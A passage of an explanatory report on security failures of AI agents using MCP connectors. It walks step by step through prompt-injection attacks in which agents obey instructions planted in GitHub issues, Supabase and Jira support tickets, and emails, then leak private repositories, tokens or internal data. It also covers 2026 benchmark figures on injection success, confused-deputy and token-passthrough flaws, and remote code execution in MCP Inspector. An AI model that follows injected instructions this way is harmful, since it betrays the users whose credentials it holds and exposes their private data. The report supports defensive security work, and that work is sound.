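4. The agent listed the repositories it could reach and read their README files, including private ones.
5. It wrote what it had found into a new version of the game's README and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

The pull request exposed the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The owner did not have to accept the pull request for this data to leak because, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out, anyone can read a pull request on a public repository.

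Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs said that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Because the same tool reads files in public and private repositories, choosing "Always Allow" for it covers both. A user who checked each call would first see ordinary-looking requests to read files in their own repositories, and would see private details only in the calls that wrote to the public repository.

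In *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, DevClass also doubted that heavy users of agents would examine every approval prompt. Some products have since reduced the number of these prompts. According to Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", in 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans to "auto mode", which lets the agent take most actions without asking.

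### A harmful sequence of permitted calls

The agent held the credentials of a user who was entitled to read the private repositories and change the public one, so GitHub correctly allowed every call. GitHub's permissions control who may read or write to a repository. They do not track where text came from, so they cannot stop an authorized person from copying a private file into a public repository. A human owner would normally know not to do that, but here a language model made the decision, and a stranger's text influenced it.

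Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Here, the agent used its access to private repositories for an attacker who could not open them.

Invariant Labs calls this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, in which injected text triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. It said its automated scanner had found this one. It called the problem a "critical vulnerability" affecting the GitHub server, but later in the post said, more accurately, that the server's code was not at fault. Invariant Labs also said the attack affected any agent using the server, whatever the model, but its experiments focused on Claude Desktop and the post gave no success rate.

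### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison had already warned about prompt injection through MCP. In his first comment on the attack, Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, identified three ingredients that he called the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set them out in full three weeks later. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has:

- access to private data,
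- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can place in front of the model, and
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The leak required access to the private repositories, the public issue and the ability to open a pull request, and it would not have happened if any one of them had been missing.

If the agent's token had covered only the Pac-Man repository, the model might still have followed the instructions in the issue. But it would have found only that repository to read, and the pull request would have repeated information that was already public.

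If the server had returned only issues written by the owner and trusted collaborators, the attacker's instructions would not have reached the model. The agent could have kept its access to every repository without leaking private data.

The third possibility is to keep the model from sending data out. The GitHub server has a read-only mode, in which the model could have read the private files but would have had no GitHub tool for publishing them. This works only if the host offers no other way to send data. Willison noted that a tool can pass on stolen data by making a web request, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. An email server connected to the same host could also send it.

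Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An agent whose token gave access only to the Pac-Man repository would have no secrets to leak, but a malicious issue could still cause it to propose damaging code.

Willison had expected the danger to come mainly from users who combined several MCP servers, one with access to private data, another that read untrusted text and perhaps a third that could send data out. GitHub's server combined all three abilities. He also explained why MCP makes such leaks harder to fix. When researchers find one in a finished product, the company usually blocks the route by which data gets out, but no single company can do that for a set of tools that the user has assembled.

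### Server, credentials, client or model

DevClass wrote that everything in the attack was "working as designed". heise blamed careless use and the server's access to the whole account, but it also called MCP itself a fundamental weakness, citing session IDs in URLs and poorly specified authentication. Fixing those flaws would not have prevented this leak, because the credentials were genuine and nobody hijacked a session.

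The three questions for locating a fault give these answers:

1. Software that follows the specification exactly is still exposed, because human approval of tool calls is only a recommendation.
2. No single code change ends the problem. A server can filter out strangers' issues, but doing so also removes legitimate reports, and the agent may read untrusted text elsewhere.
3. The flaw persists without MCP. Willison's list of similar attacks starts with ChatGPT in April 2023, 19 months before Anthropic released the protocol.

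According to these answers, the fault lies in the deployment or the model. The user's request concerned one public repository, and a token limited to that repository would have prevented the leak, so much of the fault lies in the access granted to the agent.

A narrower token is not always practical. A developer might need an agent to fix a bug in a public library and then update the private product that uses it. The agent then needs access to both repositories, so safety depends on the model ignoring the injected text. Claude 4 Opus, then a new model with extensive safety training, still followed what Invariant Labs called a relatively simple injection. The company said many off-the-shelf detectors also missed the attack.

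To warn the user before private data went to a public page, Claude Desktop would have needed to know which repositories were public. MCP's tool annotations at the time could not mark a particular repository as private.

### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs said GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching the server. GitHub has since added several protections to the server, each of which blocks part of the attack route.

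In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the remote version of the server, which GitHub hosts. The server checks the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository and blocks the call if it finds an exposed credential, such as a token or key. In most cases the user can override the block. According to GitHub's documentation, this protection is on by default for public repositories.

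Credential scanning can stop an injected instruction to paste a password into a public issue, but it would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, which leaked a salary, a plan to move abroad and the name of a repository. None of these look like credentials. GitHub acknowledged that the feature does not prevent leaks of other private data or leaks through channels it does not scan.

Two further protections followed in December. The server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). It strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that do not appear on the page. In GitHub's example, the filter removes a concealed request for a list of private repositories and leaves the visible line of code. Maintainers would be unlikely to notice such text. But the issue in the Pac-Man repository was in visible English, so the filter would have let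 it through.

The other protection, lockdown mode, filters out untrusted content in public repositories by showing the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). Tools return an error when asked to read an issue or pull request written by an outsider, and they leave outsiders' comments and reviews out of their results. Users have to turn the mode on, and it does not affect private repositories.

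The December announcement's list of tools covered by lockdown mode did not include `list_issues`. According to *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, that tool brought in the attacker's text. GitHub's guide to agentic workflows describes the mode more broadly, as a filter for issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. A filter that covers the issue list would have stopped the attack before the model read the attacker's instructions.

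Filtering by push access has a drawback for open-source projects because they rely on bug reports from strangers. Someone had already proposed such a filter when DevClass covered the attack, and the site called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. The filter also does not help if a trusted maintainer pastes an outsider's text into a comment, or if the malicious text arrives through another server.

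GitHub also let users choose the server's tools one by one. It presented this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it can also improve security, because an agent with only the tools for reading files and pull requests has no GitHub tool for publishing what it reads.

The security company Aikido reported that lockdown mode's authorization checks could incorrectly determine whether an author had push access or whether a repository was private, which let malicious users get past the filter. Version 1.0.3 fixed this. Aikido lists every release from 0.0.1 as affected, but the early ones predate lockdown mode.

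A second bug affected servers that handled several users over HTTP. According to *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, the server stored the first user's credentials and used them for everyone's lockdown checks. It could therefore misjudge who was trusted, which Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* warns could let injected content reach the model. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 and affected versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2. Unlike the original leak, both bugs were implementation flaws.

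### Rules about where data may go

Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. It published a rule for Guardrails, its own product, that compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls. If the agent has read an issue in the Pac-Man repository and then tries to open a file in a private one, the rule blocks the second call, whether or not the injection has been detected.

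The rule covers only the tools the operator includes. A call that lists all the user's repositories does not name a particular one, so if the operator leaves that tool out, the agent could still publish the names of private repositories, which were part of the original leak. The rule also blocks legitimate work across repositories, such as the library fix described above. If it checks only GitHub calls, it would not stop an agent from emailing a private file through another server.

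Information-flow control is more general. It tracks how sensitive an agent's data is and restricts where that data can go. Ntousakis built SAMOS, an information-flow control system for MCP. It runs in a gateway between the host and its servers, so every tool call passes through it. Each tool has two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes, and each label is either high or low. Optional labels list what else a tool needs, such as access to the network or particular folders.

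The gateway also keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call. In the GitHub case, the agent first reads issues from a public repository, which sets the level to low. When the injected text leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because it would bring highly confidential data into a public session.

This is stricter than necessary to prevent the leak. Another design would let the agent read the private file, raise the session's level to high and then block any attempt to write to a public repository. Blocking the read keeps secrets away from a model that may already have read an attacker's instructions, but it also stops an honest user from comparing a public bug report with private code. As future work, Ntousakis suggests that a confidential session could hand public material to a separate agent. That agent's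 answer could contain injected text, so the system would have to check it.

Labelling whole tools is also difficult in this example because GitHub's `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories, so neither label fits it. Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into separate public and private versions. Both require changes to the server. The operator or developer also has to label every tool by hand, and the system assumes that the tools can be trusted.

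According to the thesis, SAMOS blocks the attack while preserving the server's functions. The only evidence is this case study, which does not measure how often the gateway would interrupt normal work.

Two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, track individual pieces of data. CaMeL applies its rules in a custom Python interpreter, and FIDES controls which tool results the agent's planning component keeps in memory. Finer tracking can allow more legitimate work, but it requires changes to the agent, and the data is hard to label at scale. SAMOS only requires the user to replace the server addresses in the host's configuration with the gateway's address. This makes it better suited to the people Willison worried about, who combine ready-made tools and cannot redesign the agent.

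### How often models obeyed injected text in 2026

Newer models resist injected text much better than those of 2025. The most widely reported test is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which measures whether instructions in untrusted content can make an agent take harmful actions, such as stealing or destroying data. In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted results for several models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* added a figure for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a separate run in September, with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use.

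| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | Schneier |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | Schneier |
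| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0 percent in one run and 27.0 percent in the other, so the two runs evidently differed in their attacks or settings. Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent are therefore not directly comparable. Each developer's newer model did better than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. All these results predate Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

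The two columns also show that the risk is uneven. If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance of success, about 38 percent of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 20.0 percent. The model probably resists nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fails repeatedly in others. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep using it.

Low success rates still matter when attacks take little effort to repeat. If an attacker posted issues in 1,000 repositories and agents with Opus 5's single-attempt rate read them all, about two agents would follow the attacker's instructions. The real number could be lower, because the benchmark uses selected attacks, or higher if the attacker adapts the text to a particular agent. Willison made a similar point about detection products that advertise a 95 percent success rate, which he considered a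 failing grade in web security.

Other evidence is also mixed. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

A small independent experiment in July 2026 came closer to the GitHub attack. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the researcher veganmosfet (2026) asked Fable 5 to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README. Text returned by the agent's tools could still lead it to run untrusted code without asking the user. Of ten runs, the agent inspected the code carefully and refused in two, and safety classifiers intervened in four. veganmosfet judged Fable 5 probably more robust than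 Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably.

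## Connectors that held more access than the task needed

A model that resists injected text is compromised less often, but its credentials determine how much damage a successful injection can do. The GitHub leak reached private repositories because the user's token gave access to all of them. In mid-2025, researchers demonstrated similar leaks through a database and a customer help desk. The project-management company Asana also found around then that its MCP server could show one customer's data to another, though for a quite different reason.

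### Supabase: a support ticket and a key to every table

Supabase provides databases for app developers. An app often keeps all its customers' records in the same tables and relies on row-level security, rules that determine which rows each account may read or change. Supabase's `service_role` is exempt from those rules so that a developer's own software can do administrative work.

General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, described an attack on a developer who used this role through the Supabase MCP server. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quoted its main steps:

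1. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. They tell it to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and post the contents in the ticket.
2. The developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and opens the private table.
4. It adds a message to the ticket with the table's contents, where the attacker can read them.

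The agent needed only read access to the support tables to list the tickets, but its role allowed it to read and write every table. An attacker could therefore use a support ticket to reach the app's stored credentials.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security remained "fully enforced", but conceded that the server had operated at a higher privilege in this case. Both statements can be true because the rules still bind ordinary accounts, but the agent uses a role that is exempt from them, so they would not protect anyone whose credentials ended up in the ticket.

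The server already had three settings for limiting an agent, but only read-only mode would have blocked this route, by stopping the agent from writing to the ticket. As with GitHub's server, that mode would not have blocked routes through other connected servers. Project-scoped mode confines queries to one project, but both tables were in the same project. Feature groups let the user turn off sets of tools, but an agent that needs the database tools gets them for every table.

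Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow embedded commands, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reported that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live database that customers use. But Supabase noted in the same post that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and develop directly on the live one. These users are the most exposed, and they would have to change how they work to follow the advice.

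A longer-term plan was to offer tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. A token limited to the support tables would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed the instructions in the ticket, so most of the fault lies in the deployment. Supabase now hosts an MCP server itself and recommends read-only mode in its instructions, but the user still has to turn it on. The server can also prompt for confirmation before destructive database commands. Supabase calls such prompts "a guardrail, not a guarantee", because some clients can answer them automatically. The prompts might also miss this attack, because adding a message to a ticket does not destroy any data.

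### Atlassian: an outsider's ticket and an employee's rights

The Supabase case involved an unusually powerful database role, but an attack on Atlassian's software needed only an employee's ordinary permissions. Customers submit tickets through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, and a company's staff answer them. In May 2025, Atlassian released an MCP server that let AI assistants work with Jira and Confluence, its product for internal documents.

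*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated an attack in which a support engineer used an assistant to process a malicious ticket submitted by an outsider. The assistant followed the ticket's instructions with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket. The attacker never connected to the MCP server. All three researchers worked at Cato Networks, which sells a product for controlling companies' use of AI tools.

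The demonstration shows that the route existed, but not how often an attack would succeed. The researchers also found many public help-desk portals through a web search and described them as potential targets. The search could not show which companies had connected an AI assistant to their portal, so it is weak evidence of how many were exposed.

A second scenario in the post was hypothetical. An attacker with access to a partner's email account would submit a request that made the assistant add a link to every open Jira issue. An employee who followed the link would reach a fake Confluence page that would install malware. Opening a web page does not normally install anything, so the last step would need another flaw or more help from the victim.

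It is harder to say which permissions the Atlassian agent should not have had. A support engineer may need internal documents to solve a customer's problem, and has to write in tickets to reply. Those permissions could be right for the engineer's job but too broad for summarising one ticket. Cato suggested blocking or flagging tool calls that create, add or edit. Blocking them would stop this leak, but would also prevent the agent from posting replies.

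Atlassian told customers that connecting an MCP client was their choice. It advised them to give the AI only the access it needed, require approval before it made changes, and log its actions. The advice is sensible, but a company can limit an agent's access only if the connector offers narrower permissions than the employee has.

### Asana: one customer's data shown to another

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June Asana found a bug that could expose information from one customer organisation to MCP users in others, and took the server offline. According to UpGuard (2025), the information included projects, teams and tasks, within the limits of the MCP user's permissions. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. It found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that other users had viewed the exposed information.

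*Outage in Asana* (2025), IsDown's copy of Asana's status messages, shows that the company described the outage as maintenance on 5 June. Asana first mentioned a bug in these messages on 16 June, the day it notified affected customers.

This was an isolation bug, which can occur in any online service that keeps many customers' data in one system. The software has to check which organisation each request belongs to and return only that organisation's data. Asana's code failed to do this, so a user with a valid token could receive another organisation's data without any attacker, injected instruction or language model error.

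Asana fixed the fault for every customer by correcting its code. Supabase and Atlassian could not do the same, because their servers correctly carried out requests that the credentials allowed. Narrower permissions might have reduced the amount of data at risk at Asana, but they would not have fixed the fault, because an organisation should not see any of another's tasks, even a harmless one.

### Similar leaks without MCP

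Two attacks on hosted assistants show that leaks like the Supabase and Atlassian ones can happen without MCP. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and company documents. Copilot used Microsoft's own search system to find this material. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to send an employee an email.

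An attacker could email an employee text containing instructions for Microsoft's Copilot. If the employee later asked a question on a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The instructions made the model put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent those details out when it automatically loaded the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

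In September 2025, the security company Radware described a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The user had connected a Gmail account and asked the agent to research their messages. Hidden text in one email led the agent to look for personal details in the mailbox and send them to the attacker's website. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have spotted the attack on its own network. OpenAI had fixed the problem before Radware published.

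Both assistants could read far more than the question required, and both accepted text from strangers. Microsoft and OpenAI could each close the route within their own product, but that option doesn't exist when a user has assembled the tools through MCP.

### Why connectors get so much access

A developer setting up a connector usually wants it to work the first time. A key with broad permissions does that and keeps working when the developer later asks for something else, whereas a key limited to the original task would cause an error. Software credentials have long had this problem, but agents make it worse because nobody knows in advance which tools an agent will need.

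Many servers get their access through an API key, a fixed string that a service issues to software. A key may last until someone cancels it and often carries whatever permissions its owner chose at the start. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took such credentials from settings that the host stored as plain text. On the macOS computer the company examined, any account or program could read Claude Desktop's settings file, so a thief could take the keys without attacking MCP or deceiving the model.

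Some users paste keys into the chat instead, so that the model can pass them to a server. The key then enters the conversation history, which a malicious server may be able to steal, and the host may save it in a log. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf stored these logs in files that other accounts on the machine could read. A community server for Figma, a design tool, accepted a key through a tool call and then saved it in an unprotected file. On some systems, another user could also replace that key with one for their own Figma account, and the victim might then unknowingly save private designs in the attacker's account.

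The best figures on how servers hold credentials come from three security studies. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the instructions that come with open-source servers. GitGuardian searched public code for exposed secrets, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers reachable over the internet.

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories | 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% used fixed keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth |
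| GitGuardian | MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 still worked |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 internet-facing servers | 380 did not use OAuth to authenticate callers |

Skverer's study is the most useful one on how servers reach other services, but its sample is smaller than the headline suggests. About 30 percent of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. A language model read the README files and could not identify the type of credential in 26.4 percent of cases. Among the servers it did classify, about 86 percent used fixed credentials. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells software for managing such credentials, but it discloses these weaknesses in its account of the method.

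The study also found that 79 percent of API keys reached the server through environment variables. Astrix considers this a security failing, but the MCP specification recommends it for STDIO servers, so many of these developers were following the standard. The greater danger is that the host reads those variables from a plain-text file. Astrix released a free program that fetches the key from a secure store instead, but acknowledged that this doesn't reduce what the key permits.

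GitGuardian counted keys that people had published by accident. It blamed setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into configuration files, which users may then upload with their code. More than 64 percent of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, including those unrelated to MCP, still worked in January 2026.

*Exposed by Design* measured the credential that a caller presents to the MCP server, not the one that the server presents to a database or other service. Many of the 414 servers it covered required no credential, and some fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. If a server has weak caller authentication and also stores a key with more access than it needs, anyone who reaches the server can use that key.

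Similar storage problems exist outside MCP. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* described how customers supply passwords, API keys or OAuth credentials for Microsoft Security Copilot plugins, and Microsoft stores them on its servers. Those servers may be better protected than a file on a laptop, but they also hold many customers' credentials in one place.

Connectors that replace fixed keys with OAuth can still have too much access. A service may offer only coarse scopes, such as one for all files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also describes a common mistake in which a server lists every scope it supports and the client requests them all. The user sees one long consent screen, and approving it gives the agent a single token that covers every task. If that token is stolen, revoking it interrupts all the tasks that use it.

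The guide recommends starting with low-risk permissions and asking for more when a task needs them. The November 2025 specification added a way for servers to request them, called incremental scope consent. With it, a session that reads tickets can start without permission to change a database. It also adds prompts, and Supabase warned that people who must approve every tool call will tire of it. A user who approves new scopes by habit will soon hold a broad token again.

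### The confused deputy and token passthrough

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in a 1988 paper of that name. His example was a compiler with permission to write usage statistics to a system folder that also contained the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file could name it as the output file, and the compiler would overwrite it. This happened because the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to determine which applied.

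An MCP server can make the same mistake without involving a language model. Suppose a travel server lets assistants plan trips and reads appointments from a separate calendar service. The calendar service knows the travel server by a single client ID, a name that identifies the software asking for access. The travel server uses that ID no matter which assistant sent the request. The attack described in the security guide would then work as follows:

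1. Ana connects her assistant to the travel server. Her browser opens the calendar service's consent page, and she approves the travel server. The calendar service stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the travel server, which accepts registrations automatically. The attacker gives their own website as the address for login codes.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this new client.
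4. Ana clicks it. The calendar service recognises the travel server's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
5. The calendar service sends a code to the travel server. The travel server creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the travel server as Ana, including its access to her calendar.

Ana agreed to let her own assistant use the calendar through the travel server. Both requests carry the same ID, so the calendar service cannot detect that the second is for a different client. The travel server must therefore show its own consent page before it contacts the calendar service. The page must name the new client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code.

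Token passthrough is a separate fault, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Suppose Ana's assistant sends the travel server a token issued for the calendar service. The travel server forwards it to the calendar service without checking which service it was issued for. The calendar service accepts the token and Ana sees her appointments, so the setup appears to work.

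Suppose a thief steals one of Ana's calendar tokens from an unrelated notes app. The thief can already read her calendar, but the travel server will also accept the token and treat the thief as Ana, which may expose her bookings. If the thief reaches the calendar through the travel server, the calendar's records may show a misleading source for the requests. The travel server's limits on its clients may fail too, because it cannot reliably tell the clients apart.

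The safe arrangement uses two credentials. Ana's assistant presents a token whose audience, the service meant to accept it, is the travel server. The travel server checks that token, then uses a different credential for the calendar. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes two ways to get the second credential. The server can exchange the caller's token for a limited one or use its own service credential.

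If the travel server uses one powerful credential for everyone, the server itself must check what each user is allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent uses its own permissions to answer, it becomes a confused deputy.

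That paper defines the problem by the user's lack of permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition, in which injected text makes an agent use legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. The difference affects the remedy, because running the agent with the employee's own permissions solves the salary case but not the Atlassian case, where the agent already had only those permissions and the attacker was someone else.

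### What the 2025 specifications changed

The protocol's maintainers added its first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework made MCP servers responsible for issuing tokens as well as checking them, which was difficult for someone who only wanted to publish a few tools.

The June 2025 revision separated the two jobs, so that an authorization server logs the user in and issues the token, and the MCP server only has to check it. Parecki (2025), an identity specialist at Okta who took part in the work, said the change made MCP more compatible with existing OAuth systems. A company could use the login service it already had.

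The June revision also tied each token to one MCP server. The client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for something else. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token. Model Context Protocol states that the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". In the travel example, the server would reject the calendar token from the notes app because it was issued for something else.

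These requirements bind only servers that adopt the optional framework. They also depend on authorization servers, which the maintainers do not control. The client must name the intended server even if the authorization server ignores that information. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the protection still depends on the authorization server supporting it. Without that support, an MCP server cannot meet its own obligation unless it has another way to verify which server a token was issued for.

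### Enterprise-managed authorization

Under the standard scheme, each employee approves each server separately. A company with 30 connectors cannot easily see what its staff have connected, and an employee might link a personal account to a work assistant by mistake. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension, lets the company manage these approvals centrally. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) dates the extension's stable release to June 2026.

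Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how the extension uses the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work software. The employee first logs in to the AI application through the identity provider. When the application needs to reach an MCP server, its client asks the identity provider for a signed statement about the employee. The provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on the employee's group, role or other conditions. If the policy permits the connection, the client exchanges the statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee sees no separate consent page.

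The extension lets an administrator keep support staff from connecting a production database to their assistants, and withdraw access in one place when someone leaves. An existing token may keep working until it expires or its issuer revokes it, so short lifetimes still matter. The extension also centrally records who received access to which server.

The scheme is based on Okta's Cross App Access system, and Okta was the first supported identity provider. Model Context Protocol lists Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code among the first clients. Asana, Atlassian and Supabase are among the first servers, although Atlassian described its support as a private beta.

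Showing employees fewer consent pages should reduce approval fatigue, but it also gives them fewer chances to decline a connector. The maintainers advertise that approved servers connect at the first login. If a company approves email, a document store and a help desk for the same group, every assistant in that group may meet all three conditions for data theft from the start, so the administrator has to assess the servers together as well as individually.

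The extension controls which connections an employee can make but does not check each action taken through them. The writer Ehsan Hosseini made the same distinction and argued that companies still need separate rules for sensitive actions (reported in InfoQ, 2026).

### When a misled agent holds a valid token

The Atlassian attack would still work after all these improvements. Suppose the support engineer logs in through the identity provider, company policy allows the connection, and the token is new, issued for the right server and limited to what the engineer may do. When the ticket misleads the model, the server receives valid requests to read an internal document and then add a comment, and nothing in the token shows that a customer's ticket prompted them.

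*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where stricter handling of permissions would help. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains instructions to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment, because it can identify the caller but has no access to the user's original request.

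If the second agent had received a read-only token, the payment would have failed even though the first agent was deceived. That restriction would not have interfered with summarising invoices, which never requires a payment. Answering a support ticket does require writing to it, so a read-only token would prevent the help desk agent from replying. A useful rule there would let the agent post a reply but block internal data from appearing in it. Enforcing that rule requires information about which tickets outsiders can read and where each part of the reply came from, neither of which an OAuth token records.

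## June and July 2025: remote code execution in MCP Inspector and mcp-remote

In June and July 2025, security companies published details of two flaws that let attackers run programs on a victim's computer. This is called remote code execution (RCE), and it normally gives the attacker access to everything the victim's account can reach. The first flaw let a website attack a developer who was testing an MCP server. The second let a malicious server attack people who connected to it through a popular add-on called mcp-remote. Neither flaw involved a language model, whereas the GitHub, Supabase and Atlassian leaks all needed one to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

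### The Inspector's web page and proxy

MCP Inspector is the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. Tenable, a security company, reported that it was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Some developers ran it without installing it separately, because the `mcp dev` command in the Python SDK's quickstart guide starts it.

The Inspector consists of a web page, which the developer opens in a browser to test a server, and a proxy, a background program that passes messages between the page and the server. A web page cannot start programs on the user's computer, so to test a STDIO server, the page sends the proxy the command that launches the server, and the proxy runs that command.

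Any STDIO client has to start its server, a design choice that became the subject of a separate dispute in 2026. Before version 0.14.1, the Inspector's proxy would run a command for anyone who sent it a request, without requiring a password or token or checking whether the command would start an MCP server. Tenable's researchers put a command to wait ten seconds in the URL of a single request, and the computer ran it. The command ran with the privileges of the user who had started the Inspector, according to Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*.

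### How an attacker could reach the proxy

The proxy accepted connections from the network as well as from the developer's own machine, so anyone on the same office or café network could send it a command. If the developer had started the Inspector on a public server, anyone on the internet could too.

A firewall would block those connections, but it would not stop a malicious web page, because the victim's own browser sends the request from inside the machine. Browsers' same-origin policy normally prevents a page from reading another site's replies, but a server can waive this restriction, and the Inspector's proxy had waived it for every website. Tenable showed that when a victim simply visited a malicious page, a script on it could send a command to 127.0.0.1, the computer's own address, and take control of the machine.

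A stricter waiver would not have been enough on its own. Browsers send many simple requests to other sites without first checking whether those sites allow them, and check only afterward whether the page may read the reply. An attacker's command can therefore run even if the page is blocked from reading the reply. This type of attack is called cross-site request forgery.

Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, described another way to attack the Inspector, using the address 0.0.0.0. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of its machine's addresses. The address makes little sense as a destination, but some browsers treat it as the local machine, so a public website could use it to get past browser controls on requests to private addresses. Lumelsky, of the security company Oligo, called this a 19-year-old weakness and wrote in June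 2025 that Chromium and Firefox had still not fixed it. But Tenable's attack used the ordinary local address, so a browser fix for 0.0.0.0 would not have made the Inspector safe.

Both companies also described DNS rebinding, in which the attacker points a domain they control at the victim's machine. In Tenable's version, the domain's new address is 0.0.0.0, and the malicious page reaches the Inspector when it reconnects to the domain. Tenable noted that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system. The technique was already old, though mbgsec (2025) wrote that "not many people are aware of" it.

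### What version 0.14.1 changed

Anthropic made three changes to the default settings. The proxy now listens only on the local machine, so other machines cannot connect to it directly. It accepts requests only from the Inspector's own local page. It also requires a session token, a long random string that the Inspector generates at startup and includes in the link that opens the page. A hostile page can make the victim's browser send a request, but it does not have the token.

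Lumelsky compared the token to the one used by Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser. A developer can still turn off the token requirement, but only through a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

As Lumelsky wrote, the origin check completely blocked the browser attacks he had described, but the Inspector later needed another fix. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes a flaw in which a malicious MCP server returned a crafted redirect address. When the Inspector displayed the address, it could inject a script into the Inspector's page, and the script could run commands through the proxy. An origin check cannot stop a script running on the permitted page, which also has the token. Version 0.16.6 added stricter checks on the address.

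### Who found the Inspector flaw

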